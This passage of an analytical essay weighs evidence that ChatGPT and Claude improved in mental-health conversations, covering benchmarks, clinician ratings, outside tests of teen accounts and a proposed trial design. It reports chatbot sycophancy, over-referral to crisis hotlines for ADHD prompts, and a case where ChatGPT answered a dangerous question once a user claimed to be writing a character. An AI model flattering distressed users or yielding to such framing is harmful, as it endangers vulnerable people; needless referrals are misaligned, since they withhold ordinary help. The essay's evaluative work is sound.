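An agreement rate of 71% to 77% is modest, because clinicians would often agree by chance. Two clinicians who each called a random 70% of the replies desirable would agree 58% of the time. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

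Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the target reply, even though a second clinician might reject it. If clinicians who disagree each write some of the targets, the model learns from inconsistent examples.

A developer can reduce the problem by having three clinicians rate each proposed target and keeping only those that all three accept. Under the assumptions above, all three would accept about 61% of good targets and less than 1% of bad ones. Where the clinicians don't all accept a target, a reward based on a few agreed criteria may work better than a single target reply, because several different replies can score well.

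Because clinicians disagree, a single clinician would approve only about 85% of a perfect model's replies under the same assumptions. A score of 97% in an automated test therefore measures how closely the replies follow OpenAI's taxonomy, and clinicians might well approve fewer of them.

### One taxonomy for training and scoring

The main objection to these results is that OpenAI designed both the training and the evaluation. Its taxonomies define which conversations count as sensitive and which replies are good, and its detectors find the conversations to measure. If the detectors miss a conversation, it is missing from both the production estimate and any training data they select. If a taxonomy is wrong about what helps a person with delusions, training on it could raise the score while making the replies worse. BlenderBot's 99.6% safety rate had the same weakness.

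The best evidence against the concern about bad replies is that the clinicians preferred the new model's replies on all three subjects, which would be unlikely if the taxonomies had taught it to respond badly. But clinicians from the same network had advised on the approach and written ideal replies, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had produced each reply. They also rated replies to conversations that someone had already recognised as sensitive, so their ratings don't cover the ones that the detectors missed.

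OpenAI's tests were deliberately hard, so it wasn't just counting easy successes. But they covered failures the company already knew about, and Williams and colleagues' forecasts showed that known failures can be a poor guide to how a new model behaves in ordinary traffic.

Together, the three measurements make it likely that ChatGPT's replies improved in the kinds of distress OpenAI defined. They are much weaker evidence of improvement in other kinds. If detectors catch obvious cases more often than subtle ones, the improvement across all sensitive conversations could be well below 65%, as in the earlier example of blunt and gradual failures.

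### Production benchmarks

OpenAI also publishes scores on tests called Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI introduced them because recent models were getting nearly perfect scores on its older tests. The new tests use multi-turn conversations, in several languages, that resemble difficult ones from production traffic. A model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy.

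When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, its fast version, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with illicit acts but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI judged the extra failures on sexual exploitation to be of low severity and promised to work on both problems.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the August and October versions. These are the results for seven of the 13 categories, with the change in failures worked out from the scores:

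| Category | August, safe replies | October, safe replies | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | −44% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% | −58% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% | −5% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | +12% |

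The nine categories outside mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm provide only a rough comparison group, since OpenAI had also been planning to improve some of them. Failures in these categories fell by a median of about 26%, so the October version seems to have improved somewhat in general and much more on the subjects of the update. Of the two categories OpenAI had promised in August to work on, sexual exploitation improved a lot and threatening hate hardly changed.

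The two largest gains come from new tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. This puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts and share 40 of those failures. On a test made from the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 60%, although they are equally good. The self-harm tests are fairer to the August version because they already existed when it launched, and on those tests failures fell by a little under half. Earlier work on self-harm had also left less to improve.

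The October figures don't measure whether the new model had become too cautious. A chatbot that responded to every sad message with crisis hotline numbers might do well on these tests but annoy many people.

### Newer versions of the benchmarks

OpenAI's routine pre-release tests have covered mental health and emotional reliance since GPT-5.1. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated users who keep responding to the model, so that a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than previous models on all of these simulations. Graders check every reply in the simulated conversations, but only the last reply in the usual tests.

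The same card includes a pilot test on ordinary traffic, similar to Williams and colleagues' forecasts. OpenAI estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its harassment policy (99.9534% would not). On the hard tests, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 failed on 29% of conversations about threatening harassment. The models and categories differ, but the contrast illustrates why a failure rate on hard cases can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

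OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety tests. The company ran the Production Benchmarks without its other safeguards, so routing and filters can't explain the results. It also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while declining fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Readers therefore can't track the October 2025 improvement through later models by comparing published scores. To measure a trend, the company would have to run old and new models on the same test and grade them the same way.

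OpenAI has also begun to publish material closer to what an independent check would need. The October system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on performance in user-flagged cases. In September, OpenAI released an open test developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies, and outsiders can run it.

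### Anthropic's tests on shared conversations

*Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, December 2025) describes tests that use real conversations submitted through the feedback button. In these conversations, people had talked about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles with older Claude models. Anthropic had newer models continue the conversations from the middle. The older model's replies are presented to the newer model as its own, so it has to change direction if they were poor.

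The next table gives the share of appropriate responses. The invented conversations in the first two rows concern suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Invented conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations, continued from the middle | 36% | 73% | 91% |

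The models differ only slightly on single messages but clearly on the real conversations. Anthropic ran all of these tests without Claude's usual standing instructions. A separate classifier on Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects signs of risk, but the banner did not affect these scores. The results are therefore good evidence that the models themselves improved.

They are weaker evidence for training on flagged conversations. Anthropic says it trained Claude by reinforcement learning on people's preferences and on data it generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, but doesn't mention repaired conversations from the feedback button. The test also measures recovery after a bad turn, which is the situation in the example made by cutting Dana's conversation at the later point. It gives little evidence of how often Claude would go wrong in a new conversation.

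The two kinds of test gave very different results for sycophancy. When one Claude model played a user and another graded the replies, the 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when the models continued real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. For this test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting ones in which Claude had replied badly. Some may have needed little correction, which would make the low scores hard to interpret.

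Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users can find excessive, and had reduced this pushback in Opus 4.5. A developer who tested only suicide and self-harm would have ranked Opus first and missed its weakness in correcting flattery.

In later work on personal advice, Anthropic trained Claude on invented situations based on patterns in real conversations. It then tested two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, by having them continue shared conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. The results still depend on which conversations people choose to share.

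### Criticism from medical ethics

In December 2025, the blog of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published *LLMs and mental health*, a critique of OpenAI's approach by two philosophers and a psychiatry researcher. Garcia, Chua and Brah argue that having clinicians write and rate replies doesn't solve what they call the problem of atypicality. A reply that suits most users may mean something different to a person with a psychiatric condition, and the model may misread that person's words. For example, it might treat a psychotic episode as a relationship problem.

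Their main case is Adam Raine's. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first resisted answering a dangerous question and gave him crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was building a character. Most people who say this may well be telling the truth, so a clinician who saw only that exchange might write a reply that would be reasonable for a novelist but dangerous for Raine.

The case predates the October update, so it can't show that the update failed. Garcia and colleagues also attribute the clinicians' figures to GPT-5.2, which came out in December. Their argument still points to a gap in the evidence. Replies could improve by 52% on average without improving at all for one group of users, and OpenAI gives no results by type of user.

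As a remedy, they propose releasing such systems in stages under continuing oversight, starting with people who have milder conditions, such as mild anxiety, and moving to more serious conditions later. This could work for a dedicated therapy app, but a general chatbot can't easily keep people in crisis away, so it has to respond to them in the meantime.

### Common Sense Media's tests before and after a launch

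The child safety group Common Sense Media (2025) published tests of ChatGPT and three other chatbots a few weeks after OpenAI's update. It found that the chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. Developers may have mostly fixed the failures that are easiest to detect, which would explain this pattern, but the tests can't establish the cause.

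A larger assessment followed in October 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, a set of instructions, classifiers and features for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes running the same prompts in the weeks before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On the 201 that did, the results were:

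| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The ten-point falls are less likely to be chance. Nearly all replies contained a safety question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

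The changes differed widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. The chatbot also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought did not need them. Training on more examples with hotline numbers could fix the replies about depression but make this over-referral worse.

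OpenAI and Common Sense Media measured different things, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict. OpenAI tested whether replies met its own standards for teenagers, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on all six of its tests for users under 18, including self-harm and eating disorders. Common Sense Media counted referrals to help, which a reply can omit even if it avoids every forbidden detail. The group's reviewers also found much of the content clinically sound, and the chatbot did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in their tests.

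The launch also changed the instructions and features around the model, so the decline doesn't show that retraining made the model worse. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, midway through the second round of tests. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of a change of model from that of the new teen settings. It didn't calculate how well its raters agreed, and its prompts came from testers playing teenagers. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that nobody knows how closely small simulated test sets match the language of real users.

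The assessment also provides a rare outside view of OpenAI's detectors. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about a high-risk conversation. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour each, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. Before the launch, testers sent 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource on an older account. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first such prompt and the other three days after it. OpenAI may set a higher threshold for alerting a parent than for selecting a conversation to review, so these figures aren't an estimate of recall for training flags.

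### A design that would isolate the rewritten replies

A comparison of ChatGPT before and after an update combines the effects of new training data, routing, filters and the mix of users. A randomised trial could separate the model from the product by giving different groups of users each combination of the two. With invented numbers, the undesired replies per 1,000 sensitive conversations might be:

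| | Old product measures | New product measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 70 |
| Retrained model | 50 | 35 |

The full update cuts undesired replies by 65%, but retraining alone cuts them by 50%. The analysis should count every user in the group they started in, even if a router later sends the conversation to another model. Otherwise, the router could remove the hardest conversations from one group and make that group's model look better than it is.

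OpenAI has run part of such a trial. In early A/B tests, it scored a random sample of replies, flagged or not, and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But the models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training.

To isolate the rewritten replies, a developer would need to train several copies of one model with the same settings and number of examples:

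- Copy A gets the ordinary training mix.
- Copy B gets the same mix, but with some examples replaced by flagged conversations and clinicians' replies.
- Copy C gets the same flagged conversations as B, with replies that a model wrote under the taxonomy.

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the repaired conversations, and comparing B with C would show whether the clinicians' writing made a difference.

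All three copies could then write the next reply in the same real conversations, using Williams and colleagues' method, without routing or filters. No user would see these replies, so the experiment wouldn't give anyone in distress a worse answer. Measuring how people respond to the replies would require a live trial. Companies often release updates gradually anyway, so they could run one by choosing at random who gets the new model first.

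The conversations should include some that no detector picked out, along with harmless ones that resemble the sensitive ones. Clinicians who had no part in the taxonomy or the target replies should grade the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If undesired replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 230 sensitive conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the analysis ignored that the copies answered the same conversations. But only about 0.01% of ChatGPT's messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 230 by random search would take about 2.3 million messages. Sampling by classifier score, as Pinterest does, would make the search practical.

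Outsiders can't run this experiment alone because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to real conversations, which are private. A company could publish its plan in advance, train the copies and generate the replies itself, remove personal details, and pay independent clinicians to grade the replies.
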